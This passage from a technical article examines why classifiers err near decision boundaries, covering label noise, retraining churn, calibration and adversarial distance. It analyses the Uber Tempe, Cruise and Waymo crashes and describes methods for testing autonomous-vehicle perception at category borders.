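The calculation so far assumes that the two categories are equally common. Suppose instead that A is ten times as common as B, as might be true of pedestrians and cyclists on a shopping street. The bell curves don't change, but the chance that an input at $x = 0.3$ belongs to B falls from 77% to 25%, because there are so many more A's. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) notes that unequal frequencies shift the boundary by a term that depends on their logarithm. Here the most accurate threshold moves from 0 to $\ln(10)/4$, or 0.58. The counts for 10,000 inputs of A and 1,000 of B are as follows.

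| Threshold | A labelled B | B labelled A | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 23 | 250 | 97.7% |
| 0.58 | 50 | 77 | 127 | 98.8% |

The new threshold halves the number of errors, so a developer who compares accuracies will choose it. But it also raises the share of B that the classifier misses from 2.3% to 7.7%. If A is a thousand times as common as B, the most accurate threshold is 1.73. At that threshold, the classifier is 99.95% accurate but misses 39% of B.

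The classifier's probabilities are correct in all of these cases. Maximising accuracy leads it to mislabel more of the rare category, but only near the border, and an unmistakable cyclist at $x = 4$ still gets the right label. A developer can move the threshold back by giving the more dangerous mistake more weight. The shift also causes more errors when frequencies change. For example, if customers use the classifier where A and B are equally common, a threshold of 0.58 gives an error rate of 4.1%, against 2.3% for a threshold of 0.

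### Few examples and conflicting labels

A developer who knew $\eta$ could place the boundary exactly, but the classifier has to estimate $\eta$ from labelled examples, and ordinary driving data contain few near the border. At the rate Fernández Llorca and colleagues found, a dataset of 10,000 people would contain only about 30 who divide annotators evenly.

Each example near the border also carries less information. Suppose a classifier uses 25 similar examples to estimate $\eta$ for a new input. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.02 if the true value is 0.99, but by 0.1 if the true value is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual in the second case. An equally accurate estimate therefore takes more examples near the border, where the classifier has the fewest.

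Conflicting labels make this worse, even for objects that a good measurement could separate perfectly. Two annotation teams might each label half the data, with one switching from A to B at $x = -0.5$ and the other at $x = +0.5$. Between those points, half the labels are A and half are B, so $\eta$ is 0.5 for the training labels across the whole strip. The factor $|2\eta - 1|$, which is the expected accuracy lost by choosing the less likely label, is therefore zero there. The classifier can put its boundary anywhere in the strip, or switch back and forth several times within it, without changing its expected accuracy on these labels. The margin condition doesn't limit how common such inputs are, because it counts only those where $\eta$ differs from 0.5.

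A classifier's answer on an individual border case depends heavily on which examples happen to be in its training set. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the trained model as a random result of data collection, since another sample of the same kind would have given a different model and, for some inputs, a different answer. Developers can estimate the effect by resampling the training data and retraining. Riley and Collins did this for clinical risk models in 2023, according to *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026). They retrained on 1,000 random resamples of the original data and measured how much each person's predicted risk changed. Retraining a large vision network a thousand times is rarely practical, but even five or ten retrainings would identify the most unstable inputs.

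### Retraining moves the boundary

Retraining a classifier on the same data can move its boundary. A neural network starts from random values and sees its training examples in random order. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two networks trained on one dataset can therefore give very different outputs for the same input. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* cites earlier work that traced this disagreement, known as churn, to the starting values, the order of the examples and the hardware.

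In the bell-curve example, two training runs could produce different thresholds, one at −0.25 and the other at +0.25. Both would be 97.4% accurate, so a developer could not use accuracy to choose between them. They would disagree on 2.8% of all inputs, all of them in the narrow band between the two thresholds.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped the decision regions of neural networks and compared the maps between training runs. The maps were very similar between runs of the same architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) but visibly different between architectures. Similarity also depended on width, the number of units in each layer. Very narrow and very wide networks had highly reproducible boundaries, while networks in between, just large enough to fit their training data, had fragmented boundaries that changed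 from run to run.

In a later study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasound. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. All but two networks showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

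The upper figure counts an image as unstable if even one of 50 networks classifies it differently from the others, so it doesn't mean that two networks typically disagree on half the images. Lockfisch and colleagues also didn't measure how far the unstable images lay from a boundary. But they found that the disagreement was concentrated on particular images, and if two runs classify an image differently, it must lie on different sides of their boundaries.

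How much models disagree depends on which part of training is random. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in some configurations, models of similar accuracy gave conflicting answers on up to about 50% of cases. Models that differed in the order of their data, or in which units the training procedure temporarily switched off, were more accurate on average and more consistent with one another.

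Changes to a finished network can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues split trained networks into smaller components and checked whether the combined output still matched the original near its boundaries. The outputs largely matched for language models but often differed for vision models. They also warn that pruning, which removes parts of a network, may alter its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs while test accuracy stays the same. A supplier that shrinks a classifier to fit a car's computer, or retrains it for an update, should therefore repeat its tests on border cases even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

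### Confidence where the scores are close

If a classifier's probabilities were right, a planner could at least tell which inputs were close calls. Panahi and colleagues prove that the usual training penalties are smallest when the output equals $\eta$, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data would be calibrated everywhere, including at the border. But real networks have limited data and imperfect labels, and training on majority-vote labels can make them overconfident on images that people disagree about.

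In the bell-curve example, the output of the overconfident classifier, $1/(1+e^{-8x})$, differs from the true probability by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which many teams would accept. The average gap is about 12 points inside the strip from −0.5 to +0.5 and 0.6 points outside it.

In this example, grouping inputs by the classifier's score exposes the gap because every input with a score of 98% is equally close to the border. In a real system, that group would contain mostly clear pedestrians and a few border cases, so the easy inputs would largely determine the result. Testers therefore need to select border cases another way, such as by human judgements, and check calibration on those alone.

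### How far images lie from the boundary

When the input is a single number $x$, the boundary is a point on a line. A photograph has thousands of numbers, and the boundary is a surface that can pass close to the image in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for 100 correctly classified test photographs from CIFAR-10, ten from each category. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would switch the output. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the smallest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. They also tried 100 random combinations of these directions to see what happened between them.

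The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. The following accuracies are for changes along the nearest direction and the tenth.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, nearest | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
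|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A change of length 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.9% along the nearest direction and 10.5% along the tenth. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, such a change would alter each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The search found 50 directions for every photograph and stopped there only to save computing time. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which contradicts an older idea that the boundary comes close only at isolated points or sharp spikes.

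These results do not show that every photograph is a border case. An optimiser searched for the directions of change that switched the output, so the altered pictures are adversarial inputs, and a small natural change need not be in any of those directions. The length of a change also does not match how different the picture looks to people. Paiton and colleagues show a ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, and a horse that is still plainly a horse after a change of 1.2. Pixel distance to the boundary therefore measures vulnerability to deliberate alteration, but it is a poor way to find people who might be either pedestrians or cyclists.

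The total size of the boundary matters as well as an input's distance from it. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated this size by sampling points at random and checking how many lay within a very short distance of a change in output, since a larger or more convoluted boundary has more points near it. They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Among convolutional networks, which are designed for images, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate. The relationship was less reliable for other networks. A better classifier may well have a smaller border region, but this result is a correlation across small benchmark models and doesn't show how a classifier performs on inputs inside that region.

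### Sensitivity is an unreliable marker

The output changes at the boundary, so in the simplest situation, a tester can find border cases by looking for inputs where a small change affects the network's output most. For the two bell curves, the true probability of B rises by about one percentage point when $x$ moves from 0 to 0.01, but the same step at $x = 1$ adds only 0.07 points. A tester who had only the probabilities could find the boundary by looking for the steepest slope.

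Panahi and colleagues show how easily the method fails. A network usually computes a raw score and then converts it to a probability. With cross-entropy, the most common training penalty, the ideal raw score in the bell-curve example is $4x$, which has the same slope everywhere, so its sensitivity doesn't reveal the boundary. If developers instead train the raw score to match −1 and +1 by squared error, its slope peaks at the boundary again, even though the two networks classify every input identically.

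With three categories, even equal top probabilities do not guarantee a peak in sensitivity. Panahi and colleagues analysed three bell-shaped clusters at equal distances from one another. On the border between two categories, those two have equal probability, and the third has the rest. Sensitivity peaks at the border if the two leading probabilities are above about 0.38 each, but is locally lowest there if they are below that. In this model, a 45/45/10 split between pedestrian, cyclist and scooter rider would produce a peak, while 36/36/28 would produce a dip. A search for high sensitivity would therefore miss inputs where all three categories have similar probabilities.

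The layers inside a network can also react strongly to features that don't affect the final answer. In a test with two interlocking crescents of points, 19.2% of the test points had a higher internal sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary. Additional training to correct this reduced the figure to 0.12%, with almost no change in accuracy. The proofs assume idealised data, and the experiments used synthetic points and tiny networks, so they can't show how often the method fails on camera images. They do show that testers can't be sure whether a boundary is present just by checking for a peak in sensitivity.

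### Would more data or a larger model solve it?

More training data can reduce the extra error but not the floor, and the rate of reduction varies enormously. Without the margin condition, Audibert and Tsybakov give a worst-case rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of measurements per input and $\beta$ describes how smoothly $\eta$ varies. With $\beta = 1$, halving the extra error takes 8 times as much data for one measurement and 4,096 times as much for ten. The extra error usually falls faster in practice, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, and where close calls are rare it can fall faster than $1/n$. However, the gains that need the least data come from inputs far from the border.

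Lockfisch and colleagues tested the effect of model size fairly directly by comparing two networks of the same family, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters, again training each 50 times. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of stable images, those on which all runs agreed, rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, accuracy went from 83.0% to 82.8% and the share of stable images barely changed, yet 5.2% of the images switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that upgraded to the larger network would therefore have to identify its unstable images again.

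Paiton and colleagues measured the distance from photographs to networks' decision boundaries. Under ordinary training, this distance was about the same for a much larger network as for a smaller one. The training method affected the distance far more than the architecture or the accuracy did. Adversarial training increased it but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points.

These experiments tested classifiers on photographs and medical images from benchmark collections, not perception systems in service. A car's classifier has better cameras, several views of each person and far more training data, which could make its border regions smaller. Border regions would still remain as long as some inputs fit two categories, or the rule for labelling a cyclist at a red light depends on a foot that isn't visible.

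Collecting more examples of border cases still helps. With 2,500 similar examples instead of 25, the typical error in an estimate of $\eta$ near one half drops from 10 percentage points to 1. If the true value is 0.5, the classifier will still be wrong on half of such inputs, but it can output a probability close to 50%, and a planner can respond by slowing the car.

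## How an unstable label becomes a dangerous action

A planner that receives only the highest-scoring category can't slow the car in response to a near tie between categories, so a change of a few hundredths in a score can determine whether the car brakes or keeps going.

### From category to predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's recorded data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the category the car assigned to an object affected what the car did.

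The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (an unknown object). It then assigned the object a goal based on that category. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history, the series of places where it had already detected the object, to generate several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, the car changed its plan or began an emergency response.

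Two design rules made the predictions sensitive to a change of label. When an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. If the scores for "vehicle" and "other" were nearly equal, a tiny shift could make the software treat an object driving along a lane as stationary and disregard the earlier positions that showed it moving.

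A simple calculation shows how much history label flicker can cost under a rule like the first one. Suppose the software needs the same label in four consecutive frames before it can estimate an object's motion. Suppose also that each frame independently produces label A with probability $p$ and label B otherwise. The share of frames with a usable estimate is then

$$p^4 + (1-p)^4.$$

The software has an estimate 96% of the time for an object far from the border ($p = 0.99$), 41% of the time at $p = 0.8$, and 12.5% of the time at $p = 0.5$. Real labels usually last longer than these figures imply, because successive frames of a real scene resemble one another. The loss comes from the reset rather than the classifier, since software that matched detections by position alone would keep the whole history at any value of $p$.

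### Tempe, second by second

The car was driving north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The woman was walking across the road from left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The radar first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away. The table is based on the two NTSB reports on the crash, the second of which is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

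| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
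| 1.5 | Other ("unknown" in the automation report) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each new label erased the object's recorded positions, so the software predicted that the object was stationary until it had collected more, which took between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. It then predicted a path in the left lane, which would have been right for a car or a cyclist going with the traffic.

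At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane and her label had gone back to "other". Because the software treated her as stationary, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

The software detected an emergency only at this point. ATG had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path unless the human operator took over first. ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator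 when the delay began.

When the second ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting the woman. Braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

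The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the suppression's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her and already slowing gently for a planned turn. If it had immediately begun braking as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 30 mph, because the jerk limit let the deceleration build up only slowly. To stop in time within those limits, it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the system labelled her a "bicycle" and predicted that her path was in the next lane.

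### How much of the crash was label flicker?

A steady label would not necessarily have saved the woman. With a steady "vehicle" or "bicycle" label, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, and with a steady "other" label, it predicted that she would stay where she was. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously labeled the pedestrian a bicycle, so it kept the history of her movement. She was walking across the left lane the whole time, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along it. One second of sideways movement was evidently not enough to override the goal it assigned to bicycles.

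The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted that she would cross. It gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software did not identify the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded the history of any object whose category changed, and it had no goal for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The unstable label affected the predictions through the second. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for 2.7 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, she would have moved 3.5 metres sideways in that time, roughly the width of a traffic lane. If the software had kept all those positions, they would have been strong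 evidence that she wasn't following the lane, whatever her label. Discarding them therefore probably contributed to the crash, but only a rerun of the old software with that one rule changed could show whether it would have braked in time.

The missing goal had little to do with the classifier, and ATG could have foreseen the problem. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had reported people crossing between junctions, and ATG's training prepared them for this. A more accurate classifier would have made this design gap less dangerous but would not have closed it.

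The car also lacked a backup. The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, but ATG's software switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the scene with a standard car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

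NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it listed were ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing; and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. NTSB did not mention the classifier in that statement, but it found separately that ATG had failed to manage the risk from the software's limited ability to classify pedestrians and predict their paths.

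The labels mattered despite the finding of probable cause, because ATG expected its experimental software to make errors and relied on the operator to correct them. The crash is evidence that flicker can do serious harm when several other protections are missing, but it is poor evidence of how often flicker alone would be enough to cause such harm.

### What the redesign changed

When ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if the label changed. It could also treat a pedestrian as intending to cross away from a crosswalk. ATG had removed the one-second suppression and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and the car could now brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, and a second person rode in the car.

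Some of these changes help even if the software predicts the collision too late for the car to stop. For a car in the same position 1.2 seconds before impact, braking immediately under the new jerk limit would reduce the impact speed to about 22 mph, compared with about 30 mph under the old limit. Keeping the history and adding the new goal give the software a chance to predict the collision while the car can still stop.

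ATG reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and would not have hit her.

This result comes from the company itself, and the new version combined all the software changes above with others that NTSB doesn't describe. The new software classified the woman correctly, so the simulation did not test whether it could cope with a label that kept changing. A more informative test would feed the original sequence of labels into the new path prediction, then restore the old rules one at a time.

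ATG also reported that removing the suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But the cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, where the braking distance is less than a third of that at 45 mph. Fewer situations call for emergency braking at the lower speed, so this result doesn't show that ATG could have safely removed the suppression at 45 mph.

### A misjudged collision and an underrated pole

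Misclassifying an event, rather than a road user, can also lead to a dangerous action. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi's operator, Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman, but then classified its collision with her as a side impact.

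That category determined what the taxi did next. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side impact it was designed to pull over to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi drove on for about 6 metres at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It also reports that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but its software had its location wrong. Either a correct collision type or a correct location might therefore have prevented the dragging.

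*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the taxi lost track of the woman after the other car hit her and, in effect, stopped accounting for her. It also failed to detect her while it was dragging her, although one of its cameras had her legs partly in view. This is compatible with Exponent's finding if the accurate tracking came earlier. A correct "pedestrian" label was of little use once the software no longer connected it with the object the taxi had just hit.

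The collision may not have been a close call between "side" and "frontal". A classifier can also be confidently wrong far from the border, and Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so outsiders may not be able to check. The case still shows the danger of attaching opposite actions, staying put and driving on, to two categories that the software can confuse. The distinction would have mattered much less if the taxi had been required to wait for a remote operator after hitting a person.

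Waymo's 2024 recall involved the border between objects that a car must avoid and objects that it can safely touch. On 21 May that year, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, at 8 mph according to The Robot Report. The poles there stood at road level, not behind a kerb. The crash injured nobody, but Waymo recalled the software in all 672 affected vehicles.

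NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the filing that Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

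A damage score is useful because a car that brakes for every plastic bag is a hazard. But any rule that lets a car drive over low-scoring objects creates a border, and the car may drive into a pole that falls on the wrong side of it. The filing doesn't include the reason for the low score, so the cause could have been an unclear image, a lack of similar training examples or something else.

Waymo changed both the software and the map. The new map includes a hard road edge next to such poles, which removes the first condition. The car should then stay away from a mapped pole even if the pole's damage score is still too low. The software update has to handle poles that the map doesn't cover.

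### Which perception errors cause failures

All three crashes depended on more than a wrong category. A wrong label can still lead to a safe action, as when a car mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. They therefore look for a different border, the hazard boundary, which separates safe from unsafe combinations of a driving scenario and a component's behaviour.

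For each combination, a simulation measures how badly the car violates a requirement, such as keeping 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. The combination is unsafe if the violation exceeds a small threshold. The simulator moves pedestrians at random, so the same combination can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. The researchers therefore define the boundary by the probability of a violation. With a fixed number of simulations, their search method found more distinct parts of the boundary than random search or a standard genetic algorithm did.

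The Tempe record shows that a perception system can cross the border between two labels without crossing the border between two actions. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the woman's label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, but this didn't affect the car's action because both predicted paths lay outside the car's path. The change to "other" at 1.5 seconds did affect it, since the car then planned to steer around a stationary object. A count of label changes would therefore have consisted mostly of harmless ones.

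Whether a particular confusion matters can depend on how engineers write the condition for a manoeuvre. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) gives the example of a car that needs to use the oncoming lane to overtake an obstacle. The software divides the road into a grid of cells and allows the car to overtake only if something blocks its own lane and the oncoming lane is clear. "Clear" means that there is no pedestrian within 20 cells ahead, no car within 40 and no motorcycle within 60. For cars and motorcycles, the check also covers a few cells behind the overtaking car.

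At 10 cells, all three categories block the manoeuvre, so confusing them does no harm. At 30 cells, a car or a motorcycle blocks it but a pedestrian does not. At 50 cells, only a motorcycle blocks it. If a motorcycle at that distance is the only oncoming traffic and the classifier labels it a car, the software will treat the lane as clear. Confusing a motorcycle with a car is therefore dangerous only at some distances, and a tester who knows the condition can work out which ones to examine.

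Classifier errors affect the other half of the condition much less. Any kind of obstacle in the car's own lane is enough, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier calls it a tyre or debris. The obstacle may also fill several cells, and the software needs to detect it in only one. If it fills five cells and the classifier has a 10% chance of missing it in each, the chance of missing it in all five is 1 in 100,000, provided the misses are independent. They often won't be, because fog or glare can hide the whole obstacle at once.

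Fränzle and Hein conclude that a decision can be much more reliable than the individual detections it is based on. This matters because the accuracy of current classifiers can easily drop below 90% in poor visibility. They doubt that improving detection rates alone is the most effective way to make the whole system safe.

A perception system can also score very well and still make a dangerous error. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the smallest perception errors that would make a simulated car crash. They used two planners in five scenarios and first adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors per scenario. The search then deleted another car from the perception output and found the shortest gap in detection that still caused a collision. It then restored as many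 detections as it could and added small position and orientation errors, while checking that the crash still happened.

They scored the altered output with the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. A perfect score is 1. The following results are from the search for the highest-scoring output that still led to a crash.

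| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Average position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes another | 67 | 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors of a few centimetres were enough to cause a crash. Most of the outputs that caused crashes scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real driving data. The score gives every frame and every car equal weight, but the errors in these runs were concentrated on one car when it was close.

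It is unclear how likely such errors are on a real road. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the harmful errors, the crashes soon disappeared while the scores stayed high, so each failure needed a fairly specific combination of errors. But the individual errors were quite likely under a model of the detector's usual mistakes, and the researchers could not calculate the total probability of all the harmful combinations. The 100 clean runs in each scenario give limited reassurance, since a system that crashes in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a crash.

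One of the experiment's scores penalises a long continuous gap in detection more heavily than brief interruptions, because a tracker can usually keep following an object through the brief ones. This is appropriate for the simulated car, whose tracker matched objects by position and deleted one only after a full second without a detection. The same score is misleading for ATG's software in Tempe, which could detect the woman in every frame and still lose her history when the label changed.

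All the other road users in the experiment were cars, and no error put an object in the wrong category. The results are therefore strong evidence that planning can fail even when perception scores are high, but only indirect evidence about category borders. A similar search could switch an object's label between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" instead of deleting detections, and find the shortest mislabelling that makes a given planner fail.

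## Finding test inputs along a border

Switching labels in a simulator can show which confusions a planner tolerates, but testers need actual inputs from both sides of a border to find which people, objects or scenes would make the classifier confuse two categories on the road. Ordinary software testing has a simple method for choosing such inputs, but it only partly applies to classifiers.

### Testing a limit of 50

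Boundary value analysis means testing a program at the limits in its specification and just on either side of them. Suppose a driver-assistance function should work at speeds up to 50 km/h and switch off above that. The tester tries 49, 50 and 51. If a programmer wrote "less than 50" instead of "at most 50", only the test at 50 exposes the mistake, because the two versions behave identically at 49 and 51.

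The number of tests can stay small even with more than one input. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a routine that adds two whole numbers. For each number, the tester picks the smallest and largest allowed values, the value just inside each of those limits, and an ordinary value in between. This gives 25 combinations.

This works because the specification gives the limit and the right answer on each side of it. A trained classifier has no such specification. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) contrast ordinary software, whose control logic is explicit, with networks whose decisions depend on a very large number of learned parameters. They add that the correct labels needed for testing are slow and expensive to obtain.

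Images also lack the obvious neighbours that whole numbers have. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and trying every combination of five settings for each would take about $10^{2147}$ images, nearly all of them meaningless noise. Changing one colour value by one step produces a close neighbour, but it rarely changes the output and doesn't correspond to anything that happens on a street. Testers therefore have to search for borders, and should first decide which ones are worth the effort.

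### Choosing which borders to search

A classifier with 28 categories has 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 pairs, and each pair can be confused in two directions, so there are 756 ways to mistake one category for another. In Fränzle and Hein's overtaking example, mistaking a distant motorcycle for a car lets the manoeuvre go ahead when it shouldn't, while the opposite mistake only delays it.

Testers can rank the pairs by how much the car's action depends on the category, how badly a mix-up could hurt someone, and how often border cases occur. The figures below are invented, with action and harm scored from 0 to 3.

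| Pair | Change in action | Possible harm | Border cases per 1,000 km | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 2 | 3 | 20 | 120 |
| Bus and lorry | 1 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Cardboard box and concrete block | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Police officer and construction worker | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The product ranks the bus and lorry above the box and block, although driving into a concrete block could kill the people in the car. The scores for action and harm are only ranks, so a 3 doesn't mean three times as much harm as a 1. A sensible team would use the product to sort most of the list, but search every pair that scores 3 for both action and harm, even if it is rare. It can drop the pairs that score 0 for action if the planner treats both categories the same way at every speed and distance.

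The team can estimate how often border cases occur by running the classifier on recorded drives and counting the objects whose two highest scores are close. This count misses border cases that the classifier labels confidently, and it can't include categories the classifier doesn't have, such as e-scooter riders. It does show which pairs of categories rarely produce border cases. Weißl and colleagues point out that a handwritten 7 has meaningful borders with 1 and 5 but probably not with 8. Pedestrians and traffic lights presumably don't share a meaningful border either.

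### Staging real cases

Recordings of real border cases are the most realistic test inputs, but existing data contains only the cases that happened to pass the camera. Testers can stage missing cases on a closed track. For example, an actor can walk beside a bicycle, put one foot on a pedal, push off and sit down. Filming six stages of such a sequence from four directions, at three distances and in two kinds of light produces 144 recordings.

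When a test is staged with an actor on a bicycle, the tester knows where the actor's foot was even if a parked car hides it from the camera, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator's guess. But a classifier that works for one actor on one bicycle may fail on a child, a cargo bike or a rider in a long coat, so the tester needs to vary the riders, their clothing and the bicycles as well as the camera position.

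### Halving the distance between two inputs

In a simulator, the tester can change one physical property and keep everything else the same, which an actor can't do. For example, the simulator can turn a cyclist and her bicycle relative to the camera. At 0 degrees she rides straight at the camera, little of the bicycle is visible, and the classifier outputs "pedestrian". At 90 degrees the camera has a full side view, and the classifier outputs "cyclist". She is a cyclist at every angle, so any output of "pedestrian" is an error.

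Bisection takes far fewer runs than the 91 needed to test every whole degree. The tester tries the angle halfway between two angles that give different outputs, then keeps the half whose ends still give different outputs. In this invented example, the output changes at 30 degrees, but the tester doesn't know that.

| Step | Angle tested | Output | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0° | Cyclist | 0° to 45.0° |
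| 2 | 22.5° | Pedestrian | 22.5° to 45.0° |
| 3 | 33.8° | Cyclist | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| 4 | 28.1° | Pedestrian | 28.1° to 33.8° |
| 5 | 30.9° | Cyclist | 28.1° to 30.9° |
| 6 | 29.5° | Pedestrian | 29.5° to 30.9° |
| 7 | 30.2° | Cyclist | 29.5° to 30.2° |

After nine runs, including the two at the ends of the interval, the tester has a border pair less than one degree apart. In general, narrowing an interval from width $W$ to at most $w$ takes $\log_2(W/w)$ halvings, rounded up.

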